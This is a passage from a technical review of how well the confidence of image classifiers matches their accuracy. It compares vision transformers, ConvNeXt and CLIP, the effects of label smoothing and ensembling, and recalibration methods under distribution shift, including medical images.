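All of these models except CLIP were then trained on ImageNet. ViT, MLP-Mixer and BiT were more accurate and better calibrated than AlexNet and the ImageNet networks studied by Guo and colleagues. The newest designs were still better calibrated after temperature scaling, so their advantage was not only in their overall level of confidence.

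Minderer and colleagues found that overconfidence had decreased, but most models were still slightly overconfident on clean ImageNet images and became more so as corruption increased.

### Size, pretraining or architecture?

Within most families, larger models had slightly higher ECE on clean images but much lower error. In one comparison of two ViTs, the larger model had lower error (11.8% versus 19.4%) but higher ECE (1.7% versus 1.0%). ResNeXt-WSL was an exception, as its larger models had both lower error and lower ECE. The trend with size is also sensitive to how ECE is computed. Among BiT models after temperature scaling, ECE rose with the error rate for some bin counts and fell for others.

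On corrupted images, the trend reversed for most families. Error and ECE both grew more slowly in the larger models, so these models were usually better calibrated at high severities. This is a good reason not to choose a small network for its calibration on clean images.

The amount of pretraining data made little difference to calibration. Minderer and colleagues pretrained BiT models on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, then compared their expected calibration error (ECE) after temperature scaling. The smallest BiT had an ECE of 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%, respectively. A larger one had 2.72%, 3.11% and 2.36%, which shows no steady trend. Longer pretraining had a clearer effect, lowering the larger model's classification error from 23.2% to 17.6% but raising its ECE from 1.9% to 2.8%.

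Since neither size nor pretraining explained the differences between families, Minderer and colleagues concluded that architecture was probably a major cause. They noted that the two best calibrated families, ViT and MLP-Mixer, don't use convolutions, and speculated that this was important.

The argument works by elimination, and it doesn't rule out other features of training. SimCLR and BiT are both ResNets, yet SimCLR was worse calibrated at a given accuracy, so training matters even within one architecture. The convolutional networks in the study were also older designs. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, included ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows many design choices and training methods from transformers. On clean ImageNet images, the most accurate convolutional network was better calibrated than the most accurate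 transformer. Neither type was consistently better calibrated on shifted images or consistently better at detecting misclassified images.

Minderer and colleagues also asked which of two models a developer should choose if one is more accurate and the other better calibrated. They compared a large BiT model with a small one that had 8 points higher error and 0.9 points lower ECE. Each model could decline to classify its least confident images for a fixed penalty. The large model had a lower total penalty from errors and declined images unless the models declined more than 70% of the images. But the test fixes the share of declined images, so it doesn't cover systems that accept every answer above a fixed confidence threshold.

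### Underconfident on ImageNet

Hekler and colleagues compared three models they call "current-generation" (ConvNeXt and the transformers BEiT and EVA) with a ResNet-50, a ViT and a Swin Transformer. The label is relative, since the three designs date from 2021 to 2023.

| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 86.2% | 0.094 | 0.016 |
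| ViT-B/16 | 81.8% | 0.038 | 0.021 |

ConvNeXt was more accurate than the ViT, but its ECE was two and a half times as high. The reliability diagrams show that ConvNeXt's confidence was mostly below its accuracy. The other two newer models were also underconfident, while the older models were overconfident.

Hekler and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and calibration that contradicts the earlier study. The conflict is smaller than that suggests, because fitting a single temperature removed 83% of ConvNeXt's calibration error and left it slightly better calibrated than the ViT. Most of the error was therefore in the scale of the logits.

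Unlike the other models, Swin had an ECE that hardly changed with temperature scaling. Hekler and colleagues suspect that something in its design is the cause. Alternatively, Swin may have been overconfident in some confidence ranges and underconfident in others, as some of the label-smoothed networks were on CIFAR-10.

### How a shift cancels underconfidence

On corrupted images, the older models' ECE rose with severity, as in earlier studies, but the newer models' ECE fell even as their accuracy dropped. The same contrast appeared on ImageNetV2, the repeat of the ImageNet test set, where ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the three newer models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones.

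The newer models' improvement is mostly arithmetic. Suppose that a model's average confidence on clean images is $u$ below its accuracy. A shift then lowers its accuracy by $\Delta_a$ and its confidence by $\Delta_c$. The new difference is

$$\text{confidence} - \text{accuracy} = -u + (\Delta_a - \Delta_c)$$

Under a shift, confidence usually falls less than accuracy, so the term in brackets is positive. If $u$ is zero, the model immediately becomes overconfident. If $u$ is 0.09, the first 9 percentage points of excess confidence cancel the underconfidence, and calibration appears to improve.

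A model's ECE can fall under distribution shift even if its confidence does not change. For example, a model that gives every image a confidence of 0.77 and is right 86% of the time has an ECE of 0.09. If it still gives every shifted image 0.77 but is now right 77% of the time, its ECE falls to zero. A falling ECE is therefore not evidence that a model's confidence tracks the difficulty of the images.

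Recalibrating an underconfident model on clean images can make it overconfident on shifted ones. A temperature below 1 raises the model's confidence to match its accuracy on clean images, but it also raises confidence on shifted images, where it may already be high enough. The table shows an invented two-class model that gives the same confidence to every image within a table row. A temperature of 0.67 calibrates this model on clean images.

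| Images (invented) | Accuracy | Confidence at T = 1 | ECE at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 0.67 | ECE at T = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Light corruption | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Medium corruption | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| Heavy corruption | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.07 |

Temperature scaling improves calibration in the first two rows and worsens it in the last two. Hekler and colleagues observed this with EVA. Scaling raised its ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two highest corruption severities, and also worsened its calibration on ImageNetV2. ConvNeXt, which was less confident before scaling, still benefited on ImageNetV2. But scaling worsened its calibration on ImageNet-A, the set of photographs that other networks misclassified.

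The ImageNetV2 results show little sign that any of the newer models' apparent robustness is real. If the newer models stayed underconfident in every bin and the older ones stayed overconfident, confidence moved towards overconfidence by 2.2 to 3.7 points in the newer models and by 1.6 to 5.1 points in the older ones. These ranges overlap, so the two groups differed mainly in their calibration before the distribution shift. A newer model that crossed from underconfidence into overconfidence would have moved further than its change in ECE suggests.

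Newer models are better calibrated than older ones under severe shifts. Hekler and colleagues report that confidence rose much less relative to accuracy in the newer models, and that ConvNeXt remained underconfident even under severe shifts. After recalibration on clean images, so that no model started out underconfident, the newer models still had lower ECE than the older ones on severely shifted images. Their higher accuracy probably explains part of this difference.

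### Label smoothing as the common factor

Hekler and colleagues did not try to separate the possible causes of the underconfidence, which include architecture, pretraining and regularisation. To help narrow these down, the table combines the training settings from the papers that introduced the models, *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), *BEiT* (2021) and *EVA-02* (2023). The models in *BEiT* and *EVA-02* first learn to fill in hidden patches of images. CutMix, used in two of the three recipes, resembles mixup but pastes a rectangle from one image into another and splits the label in proportion to area. The first pretraining dataset, called both ImageNet-21K and ImageNet-22K, contains about 14 million images.

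| Model | Pretraining | Label smoothing in final training | Mixup and CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-22K with labels | 0.1 | In pretraining only |
| BEiT-B | Hidden patches, then ImageNet-22K with labels | 0.1 | In final training |
| EVA-02-S | Hidden patches of ImageNet-21K images | 0.1 | Neither |

The cited papers may not describe the exact models that were tested. Hekler and colleagues cite the original *EVA* (2022) for a small model, EVA-S/14, but that paper describes a model with a billion parameters, and the small size comes from *EVA-02*. The settings listed in *BEiT* may also differ from those of the downloaded version, which had an extra stage of labelled training.

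All three recipes use label smoothing of strength 0.1 in the final training on ImageNet. Mixup and CutMix can't be necessary for the underconfidence if EVA used neither. Pretraining on the larger ImageNet collection isn't sufficient to cause it, because the ViT was also pretrained on that collection and its ECE was only 0.038. Minderer and colleagues note that they trained none of their ViTs with label smoothing. The ViT that Hekler and colleagues tested has the same design as one of those, and its recipe was probably similar.

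The size of ConvNeXt's error also fits. With 1,000 classes, smoothing of 0.1 and an accuracy of 86.2%, a model that learned its targets perfectly would have an average confidence of

$$0.9 \times 0.862 + 0.0001 = 0.776$$

which is 8.6 points too low. The measured ECE was 9.4 points. Smoothing could therefore produce nearly all of the error if the network had little overconfidence of its own to offset it. The Inception-v4 that Müller, Kornblith and Hinton trained with the same strength of smoothing had a much smaller ECE, but it had been clearly overconfident without smoothing.

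The billion-parameter EVA used label smoothing of 0.3 in its final training. By the same calculation, a model with 90% accuracy could be underconfident by 27 percentage points. EVA may therefore be slightly or severely underconfident, depending on which version a developer downloads.

In the wider comparison by Minderer and colleagues, one family, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, behaved like the later models of Hekler and colleagues. It was strongly underconfident on clean images, and its ECE fell under corruption. It was also the only family trained with label smoothing. Minderer and colleagues then obtained more direct evidence by training several copies of one EfficientNet on ImageNet, changing only the strength of smoothing, and testing them on corrupted images.

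Without recalibration, a smoothed network always had the lowest ECE, and the best smoothing strength depended on the severity of the corruption. After temperature scaling on clean images, the network without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity. ResNets behaved similarly. Smoothing had adjusted the networks' confidence to suit a particular amount of shift, but it had not made confidence track accuracy any better as the shift changed.

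This experiment shows that a training recipe can produce the whole pattern within a single architecture, but not that smoothing is the only cause in ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA. Swin is a possible counterexample. Its ECE rose under shift, though it may well have learned from soft labels too, since Pinto and colleagues describe ConvNeXt's training recipe as very close to those of transformers. Hekler and colleagues tested a Swin with no pretraining beyond ImageNet, so overfitting may have offset the effect of its labels. Testing this would require training the same Swin with and without smoothing, and with and without pretraining.

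A model's release date explains much less. Swin and BEiT both appeared in 2021, but Hekler and colleagues count Swin as an older model and BEiT as a newer one.

Hekler and colleagues suggest that underconfidence may be preferable in medicine, but that depends on how a system uses the confidence. A network that perfectly learned ImageNet labels with smoothing of 0.1 would never give a confidence above 0.9001. A system that accepts only answers with confidence above 0.95 and refers the rest to a person would then refer every image.

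### Medical images

Hekler and colleagues got quite different results on four medical datasets. They took a ResNet, a ViT, a ConvNeXt and a BEiT pretrained on ImageNet, and replaced the last layer of each with a new one for the medical classes. They first trained only that layer, then the whole network, with lower learning rates for the early layers.

| Dataset | Images | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 780 | Benign or malignant |
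| Skin lesions | 10,015 | Seven types of lesion |
| Retinal scans | 109,309 | Four conditions |
| Children's chest X-rays | 5,586 | Pneumonia or not |

The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four. On ImageNet, however, ConvNeXt was worse calibrated than the ViT, so ranking models by their calibration on ImageNet is a poor way to choose one for a clinic.

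Hekler and colleagues attribute the convolutional networks' advantage to their built-in focus on local patterns, such as edges and textures, which suits the subtle differences in medical images. They did not test this explanation. The breast dataset has only 780 ultrasound images in total, so its result is much less precise than the retinal one. The overall pattern is still unlikely to be due to chance, because it appeared across four datasets.

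The improvement under shift also disappeared. Hekler and colleagues applied 15 corruptions to the skin images, including some typical of dermatology, such as dark corners or writing. ECE rose with the error rate for every model, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. ConvNeXt still had the lowest ECE, while BEiT's increased the least.

ConvNeXt and BEiT had the same architectures in the medical training, so architecture alone can't explain why their ECE fell on corrupted ImageNet images. Hekler and colleagues credit the original training, especially the extensive pretraining on similar images. Label smoothing could also explain the difference, because it deliberately makes a network underconfident and a distribution shift can offset that underconfidence. Hekler and colleagues don't mention smoothing or mixup in their account of the medical training, and a network that finishes training on hard labels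 has no such underconfidence to offset.

### Classifiers made from class names

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), can classify images without training on the task. During pretraining it learns to match images with their captions. A user then writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a tench", and the model compares the image with every text. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) gives the probability of class $i$ as

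$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

where $s_i$ is the cosine similarity between the features of the image and those of the text for class $i$. This is softmax with logits $s_i$ and temperature $\tau$. If an image has similarities of 0.30 and 0.28 to two classes, a $\tau$ of 0.01 gives the first a confidence of 0.88, and a $\tau$ of 0.02 gives it 0.73.

The model's confidence thus depends heavily on a temperature learned by matching images with captions. That training does not directly fit the temperature to a user's list of classes.

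CLIP's calibration varies with its training data. Minderer and colleagues found OpenAI's CLIP models well calibrated for their accuracy. In *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023) tested models from OpenCLIP, a project that repeats CLIP's training method on public data. They found these models overconfident on ImageNet and on the drawings and sculptures of ImageNet-R. They think the results differ because the studies tested different versions of CLIP. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) supports this explanation. It found that CLIP models trained on different subsets of one public dataset could have similar accuracy but different calibration, and it concludes that CLIP is not consistently better calibrated than other models.

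The study by Vishniakov and colleagues also bears on the question of architecture, because it crosses two designs with two kinds of training.

| Design | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | ImageNet labels | 85.5% | Slightly underconfident |
| ConvNeXt | ImageNet labels | 85.5% | Slightly underconfident |
| ViT | Captions only | 67.0% | Overconfident |
| ConvNeXt | Captions only | 66.3% | Overconfident |

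Whether the models were overconfident or underconfident varied with their training, not their architecture. Lower accuracy can't fully explain the CLIP models' higher ECE, because on ImageNet-R they were more accurate than the models trained on labels and still had higher ECE. Among the models trained on labels, ConvNeXt was better calibrated than the ViT, whereas Minderer and colleagues had found older convolutional networks to be worse calibrated than ViTs. The ConvNeXt result and the pattern across training methods are both hard to reconcile with a general advantage for transformers.

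CLIP's accuracy usually holds up better under natural shifts than that of ordinary ImageNet models, so its confidence doesn't need to fall as much to match its accuracy. Adapting CLIP to a task can undo this advantage. In OpenAI's tests, adapting it to ImageNet raised its ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 percentage points but slightly lowered its average accuracy on shifted images. If its confidence rises along with its ImageNet accuracy, it will be overconfident on the shifted images.

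*Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters* (2024) attributes the calibration problems of adapted CLIP models to an increase in the range of their logits, which resembles the growth of logits in ordinary networks. Restricting the logits to the range they had before adaptation considerably improved calibration on shifted images without reducing accuracy.

### Models that answer in words

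Multimodal language models write answers to questions about images, so a user can ask one to name the object in a photograph. A developer can measure the model's confidence by reading the probabilities of the words in its answer, by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the answers agree, or by asking it to state a percentage. These measures can disagree, and none of them is a softmax over a fixed list of classes.

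*Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* (2026) describes multimodal large language models as severely overconfident in their answers and calls research on their calibration "nascent". *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) notes that earlier studies mostly examined one kind of confidence or a narrow range of settings, and proposes a recalibration method that combines word probabilities with stated confidence. Both papers study general questions about images, which often require reasoning as well as recognition. Their results are a reason not to take a stated "95% sure" at face value, but they don't measure how overconfident such a model would be on ImageNet's 1,000 classes or on a hospital's scans.

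## Which corrections survive a shift?

Averaging several networks usually improves calibration on shifted images, and so do some recalibration methods designed for shift. Most of these methods work partly by lowering confidence in general, so a network that is well calibrated on shifted images is often underconfident on ordinary ones. How much to lower confidence depends on how much the shift has reduced accuracy, and measuring that requires labelled examples of the shifted images.

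### Why averaging lowers confidence

A deep ensemble averages the probabilities of $M$ networks and predicts the class $\hat{y}$ with the highest average. If $p_m(k)$ is the probability that network $m$ gives class $k$, the ensemble's confidence is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(\hat{y}) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_k p_m(k)$$

because no network gives $\hat{y}$ more than it gives its own favourite class. Suppose three networks choose between classes A and B. Two give A a probability of 0.95 and the third gives it 0.05. The ensemble predicts A with confidence 0.65, although each network has a confidence of 0.95 in its own answer. If all three had given A 0.95, the ensemble's confidence would also have been 0.95.

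A temperature of about 4.8 would also lower a single network's confidence from 0.95 to 0.65, but it would do so for every image with that confidence. Averaging lowers confidence only where the networks disagree. It can't correct mistakes they all share, so if all three are 95% confident in the same wrong answer, the ensemble is too.

Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, measure the effect for two classes. Let $Y$ be 1 if the true class is A and 0 otherwise, and let $p$ be the probability that a network gives A. Their score is

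$$D(p) = \mathbb{E}\left[(Y-p)^2 - p(1-p)\right]$$

The first term is the network's squared error and the second is the squared error it would have if its probabilities were right. The score is zero for a calibrated network, and lower scores mean less confidence for the same squared error. For the average $\bar{p}$ of $M$ networks,

$$D(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i D(p_i) - \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j}\mathbb{E}\left[(p_i-p_j)^2\right]$$

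The last term grows as the networks disagree more, and it is 0.36 for the image in the example. If every network is calibrated and any two of them differ, the ensemble's score is below zero, so the ensemble is not calibrated.

### Calibrated networks can make an underconfident ensemble

Rahaman and Thiery confirmed this with ResNets trained on all of CIFAR-100.

| Networks | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
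| Single networks | 70.8% | 9.8% |
| Their average | 78.4% | 5.9% |
| Single networks, each temperature-scaled | 70.8% | 2.1% |
| Average of the scaled networks | 78.4% | 13.2% |
| Average, then temperature scaling | 78.4% | 3.4% |

Scaling each network before averaging produced the worst calibration in the table. The scaled networks' average confidence was at most 72.9%, which is 2.1 points above their accuracy. Averaging their predictions can't raise that confidence, but it raised accuracy to 78.4%, so the ensemble was underconfident by at least 5.5 points. The average of the unscaled networks was also underconfident at some confidence levels. Its mean confidence was at most 80.6%, only 2.2 points above its accuracy, so overconfidence alone can't explain its ECE of 5.9%.

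Wu and Gales (2021) prove in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* that if average confidence equals average accuracy for both the individual networks and their ensemble, the ensemble can't be more accurate than its members are on average. An ensemble that is more accurate than the average of its calibrated members is therefore underconfident overall.

The ensembles that Ovadia and colleagues tested were thus well calibrated only because their members were overconfident. It is partly luck whether averaging lowers confidence by the right amount to cancel that overconfidence. Wu and Gales trained ensembles on CIFAR-100 and, without any correction, measured an ECE of 1.6% for DenseNet-121s but 11.6% for LeNets. Guo and colleagues had found a single LeNet fairly well calibrated on the same dataset, so averaging probably made the LeNet ensembles underconfident. Fitting a single temperature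 after averaging reduced their ECE to 2.2%.

Both papers conclude that a developer should recalibrate the ensemble's output rather than its members. Rahaman and Thiery also tried fitting one shared temperature to all the members so that their average prediction was well calibrated. This worked about as well and left each member slightly overconfident. But these comparisons of calibrating before and after averaging used ordinary test images.

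### Fitting the correction to noisy images

Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, add random pixel noise to the held-out images before fitting the correction. They choose ten evenly spaced accuracy levels, from the network's normal accuracy down to random guessing, and search for the amount of noise that lowers accuracy to each level. They then fit an ordinary recalibration method to all ten noisy copies of the held-out set at once, keeping the original labels.

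The tests covered 11 networks and used changes other than the noise used for fitting, such as rotation and zoom for CIFAR-10 and the standard corruptions for ImageNet. Fitting temperature scaling on noisy images lowered its average ECE for nine of the networks. Average ECE fell from 15.8% to 5.3% for a VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, but rose from 4.5% to 9.3% for one on ImageNet.

On clean ImageNet images, temperature scaling fitted this way left the networks about as badly calibrated as they were with no recalibration. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from old confidence to new, avoided most of this problem, and its calibration under shift improved for all 11 networks. Tomani and colleagues suggest that a single temperature isn't flexible enough to suit both clean and badly damaged images. Isotonic regression can change the predicted class, though on ImageNet this barely affected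 accuracy.

### A separate temperature for each image

Another approach gives unfamiliar-looking images a higher temperature. Rahaman and Thiery's CIFAR-10 results give a reason to try this. Confidence fell as test images got further from the training images, but accuracy fell faster, so overconfidence grew with distance.

Density-Aware Calibration, or DAC, which Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023) describe in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, uses that distance directly. At several layers $l$ of the network, it compares the image's features with those of the training images and records the distance $s_l$ to the $k$-th nearest one. The image's temperature is

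$$T(x) = w_0 + \sum_l w_l\, s_l$$

The weights $w_l$ can't be negative, since a negative weight would make the network more confident about outliers. The method chooses the weights that minimise the squared error on clean held-out images. A developer can then apply another recalibration method.

The invented cat-and-dog network from earlier needed a temperature of 2 on clean photographs, 3.2 in light fog and 7.4 in heavy fog. Suppose the distances $s$ to the training images, measured in one layer, were 0.3, 0.5 and 1.2. A temperature of $0.2 + 6s$ would then be right in all three conditions. But DAC has to learn the slope of 6 from clean photographs, by comparing those slightly closer to the training images with those slightly further away, and the slope may not be the same in fog.

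Adding DAC to temperature scaling lowered the average ECE of all 12 networks tested on CIFAR and ImageNet images, which ranged from clean to heavily corrupted. The largest drop was from 11.5% to 6.5%, while some networks improved by almost nothing. For a ViT, temperature scaling alone raised the ECE from 3.8% to 4.2%, and adding DAC only brought it back to 3.8%. DAC gave little importance to the logits, which are all that most recalibration methods use. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) applies the idea to 3D object detection, replacing the distance with an estimate of how common an image's features are.

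Kim and Kwon (2024), in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, use only the logits, through the energy score, which reflects their overall level. Their method fits one bell curve, $P_1$, to the scores of correctly classified images and another, $P_2$, to the scores of misclassified images together with images unrelated to the task. Each image then gets the temperature

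$$T(x) = T_0 - \theta_1 P_1(x) + \theta_2 P_2(x)$$

where $T_0$ comes from ordinary temperature scaling, and $P_1(x)$ and $P_2(x)$ are the heights of the two curves at the image's energy score. The method fits $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ by minimising squared error on the labelled and unrelated images. The target for an unrelated image is zero for every class, and since the probabilities must sum to one, the closest the network can get is to make them all equal.

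The logits (4, 2, 1) and (−6, −8, −9) both give a confidence of 0.84 but have very different energy scores. If the method assigned them temperatures of 1 and 3, the first image's confidence would stay at 0.84 and the second's would drop to 0.53.

### Using unlabelled images from the new source

A developer often has new images but no labels. In *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023) use such images to decide how strong the correction should be. They focus on the ratio of wrong to right answers because this ratio affects which temperature minimises the loss.

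Their method fits two corrections. The first uses the ordinary held-out images. The second uses a much harder set, which contains all the held-out images that the network got wrong and only a tenth as many that it got right. For a ResNet-152 on ImageNet, this reduced 25,000 images to 5,885, of which the network classified about 9% correctly. The method then blends the corrected logits, giving the ordinary correction the weight

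$$\alpha = \frac{\text{average confidence on the new images}}{\text{average confidence on the held-out images}}$$

Suppose the ordinary correction multiplies logits by 0.8 and the hard one by 0.2. If average confidence is 0.80 on held-out images and 0.60 on new ones, $\alpha$ is 0.75. The blend multiplies logits by 0.65, equivalent to a temperature of about 1.5.

Zou and colleagues also tested fitting on noisy images. The table gives the ECE of the ResNet-152 with spline recalibration, which fits a smooth curve from confidence to accuracy. The easy version of ImageNetV2 contains the most frequently picked images.

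| Test images | No correction | Fitted on ordinary images | Fitted on noisy images | Blend of two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2, matched | 9.5% | 4.5% | 5.4% | 2.8% |
| ImageNetV2, easy | 4.3% | 1.3% | 9.3% | 1.1% |
| Sketches | 24.6% | 19.6% | 8.0% | 6.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 17.9% | 13.1% | 2.9% | 6.9% |
| ImageNet-A | 50.9% | 45.4% | 32.4% | 31.1% |

Fitting on noisy images did well on drawings but raised the error on the easy photographs to more than twice its uncorrected level. The blend avoided that because its strength depends on the new images. It also left calibration on ordinary ImageNet images essentially unchanged. On the most heavily corrupted ImageNet images, the blend gave a ResNet-50 an ECE of 4.8%, compared with 8.8% for a deep ensemble without recalibration.

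The weakness is that $\alpha$ depends on the same confidence that needs correcting. If a shift lowers accuracy but leaves confidence unchanged, $\alpha$ stays at 1 and the method applies the ordinary correction. Zou and colleagues found that $\alpha$ was close to the best value on ImageNetV2 but further from it on sketches and ImageNet-A. The ECE on ImageNet-A was still 31%, which is very poor. The method also needs a batch of images from the new source, so it can't adjust to a single unusual image.

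### Eight natural shifts

The evidence for most of these methods comes mainly from tests on artificial corruptions. Roschewitz and colleagues ran the broadest test on natural shifts, covering 420 trained models, five training losses and ten recalibration methods.

| Task | Training images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Animals, 17 classes | Some varieties of each class | Other varieties |
| Everyday photographs, 30 classes | Some varieties of each class | Other varieties |
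| Camera traps, 182 classes | Some locations | Other locations |
| Objects, 345 classes | Photographs | Clip art, paintings, sketches and other drawings |
| Chest X-rays, 2 classes | One collection | Another collection |
| Diabetic eye disease, 5 classes | One collection | Two others, with different equipment |
| Breast density in mammograms, 4 classes | One scanner model | Mainly other models |
| Tissue slides, 2 classes | Three hospitals | Two hospitals with different staining |

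Kim and Kwon's method had an advantage over ordinary recalibration because it also used unrelated images. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore used the same texture photographs with the other methods. For temperature scaling, they added unlabelled textures equal to about 10% of the calibration set, assigned each texture the same target probability for every class, and fitted a single temperature to the combined set. On shifted images, this worked at least as well as Kim and Kwon's method. Across all the recalibration methods, adding textures made a significant difference, but once every method used them, the choice of method made no significant difference.

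Textures can improve temperature scaling even in a task as different as mammography because they raise the fitted temperature, which lowers confidence on every image. Suppose a texture produces the logits (4, 1, 0). Their average is 3.8 when weighted by the network's probabilities but only 1.7 when weighted by the equal targets, so this image pushes the fitted temperature up. The textures need not resemble the shift to have this effect. They provide a safety margin whose size depends on how many the developer adds. The best amount varied with the dataset, and 10% was a reasonable compromise for most.

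A safety margin can worsen calibration when no shift occurs. On several tasks, recalibration with textures gave much better calibration on shifted images but clearly worse calibration on ordinary ones. DAC didn't consistently solve this problem. It helped on mammograms, for example, but worsened calibration under shift on tissue slides with some recalibration methods.

Training with both label smoothing and an entropy penalty creates a similar margin. Before recalibration, this combination had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, and neither component alone was as consistent. Its unadjusted probabilities on shifted images were not significantly worse than those of any method that used textures. After recalibration, though, no special loss consistently beat ordinary training, so a developer who plans to recalibrate has little reason to change the loss to improve calibration.

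Starting from a large pretrained model, such as CLIP or DINOv2, improved calibration on both ordinary and shifted images, whichever recalibration method was used afterward. Model size doesn't explain the improvement, because larger models trained from scratch tended to be worse calibrated, and a ViT that started from DINOv2 was better calibrated than the same ViT trained from scratch. Minderer and colleagues had found that the amount of pretraining mattered little, but all their BiT models were pretrained and then fine-tuned on over a million ImageNet images.

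Textures still improved calibration under shift in the pretrained models. Temperature scaling with textures gave the best average calibration across ordinary and shifted images on six of the eight tasks.

### Before or after averaging

The advantage of Roschewitz and colleagues' three-model ensembles under shift held with every recalibration method, and ensembles of pretrained models did best of all.

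Their advice on the order of scaling and averaging is the opposite of Rahaman and Thiery's. On shifted images, scaling each member before averaging always gave a lower ECE than scaling the ensemble afterwards. On ordinary images, scaling afterwards was better for five of the eight tasks.

Averaging calibrated members makes the ensemble underconfident on ordinary images, by at least 5.5 points in the CIFAR-100 example. A shift then cancels some of this underconfidence, as it does in the newer image models. Scaling after averaging corrects the underconfidence on ordinary images but leaves none to offset the effect of a shift. Whether to scale before or after averaging therefore depends on whether ordinary or shifted images matter more to the user.

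This may also be why training with textures often worsened the calibration of ensembles, even on shifted images. Averaging the members' predictions already lowers confidence, and training with textures lowers it further. On shifted eye scans, mammograms and tissue slides, ensembles trained with textures were often less well calibrated than ensembles with ordinary temperature scaling. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore recommend textures for single models only.

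Lowering confidence can be a mistake even under a shift if the networks are underconfident from the start. Rahaman and Thiery trained networks with strong mixup on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and tested them on noisy images. Averaging the networks' predictions, which lowers confidence, raised the ECE from 6.6% to 15.1%. Scaling after averaging cut it to 1.7%.

### Recent tests

*Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) supports the view that recalibration on familiar images is not enough. It tests networks on new varieties of known classes, the same kind of shift as in two of Roschewitz and colleagues' tasks. On one dataset, temperature scaling gave a ResNet-50 an ECE of 1.4% on familiar varieties but only lowered the ECE on new ones from 21.7% to 17.8%, and the network stayed overconfident at every level of confidence. The best result among four datasets was a fall from 19.3% to 8.3%. None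 of the five architectures became as well calibrated on new varieties as on familiar ones.

Pretraining may be better than starting from scratch, but it doesn't guarantee good calibration under an unfamiliar shift. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests large models for satellite images under cloud cover. With moderate cloud, a model pretrained on satellite data had an ECE of 40.0%, and a temperature fitted on clear images didn't help (40.3%). Replacing the model's output layer with one based on Gaussian processes, a statistical method that estimates uncertainty, roughly halved its overconfidence under heavy cloud at similar accuracy. It also tripled the ECE on clear images, from about 3.6% to 10.8%, the same trade-off that Roschewitz and colleagues found.

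### What unlabelled images can't reveal

If two hospitals send identical batches of unlabelled images to the same network, 80% of its answers might be right at the first and only 50% at the second, where the disease is rarer. A recalibration method that uses only the images and the logits, however many images there are, must give both hospitals the same average confidence, which will differ from the accuracy by at least 15 percentage points at one of them.

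Every correction in this section therefore depends on a guess about the shift. Fitting on noisy images assumes that confidence and accuracy will be related in much the same way on new images. DAC assumes that accuracy falls with distance from the training images at the same rate as it does among clean images. Blending two corrections assumes that average confidence indicates how hard the new images are.

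Under some conditions, labelled images from the old source are enough. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a paper on language models that act as judges, names two: the relation between inputs and labels must stay the same, and the old source must cover every kind of input found in the new one. A developer can then weight each old image by

$$w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{new}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

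An earlier example had equal numbers of easy images, all classified correctly, and hard ones, of which the network got 80% right. In the new test set, four images in five were hard. The weights are 0.4 for easy images and 1.6 for hard ones, and the weighted accuracy on the old images is

$$0.5 \times 0.4 \times 1.0 + 0.5 \times 1.6 \times 0.8 = 0.84$$

This is exactly the network's accuracy on the new set, and finding it required no new labels. But the calculation fails if the new images are foggy and none of the old ones are, because there are no foggy examples to weight. It also fails for the two hospitals, where the same image is more likely to show disease at one than at the other.

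## How much does a low calibration error tell us?

Researchers usually compare networks and recalibration methods by their ECE. A low ECE on a large test set is good evidence that confidence roughly matches accuracy there, but small differences in ECE can come from chance or from the choice of bins. ECE also doesn't measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and some methods that lower ECE make this separation worse.

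### Chance creates gaps

Suppose a perfectly calibrated network gives 67 images a confidence of 0.8. It should get about 54 of them right, but the actual number varies, like the number of heads in 67 tosses of a biased coin. With $n$ images at confidence $p$, the accuracy has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a roughly normal distribution, the average absolute deviation is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times the standard deviation, so the expected gap between confidence and accuracy is

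$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{\pi n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{67\pi}} \approx 0.04$$

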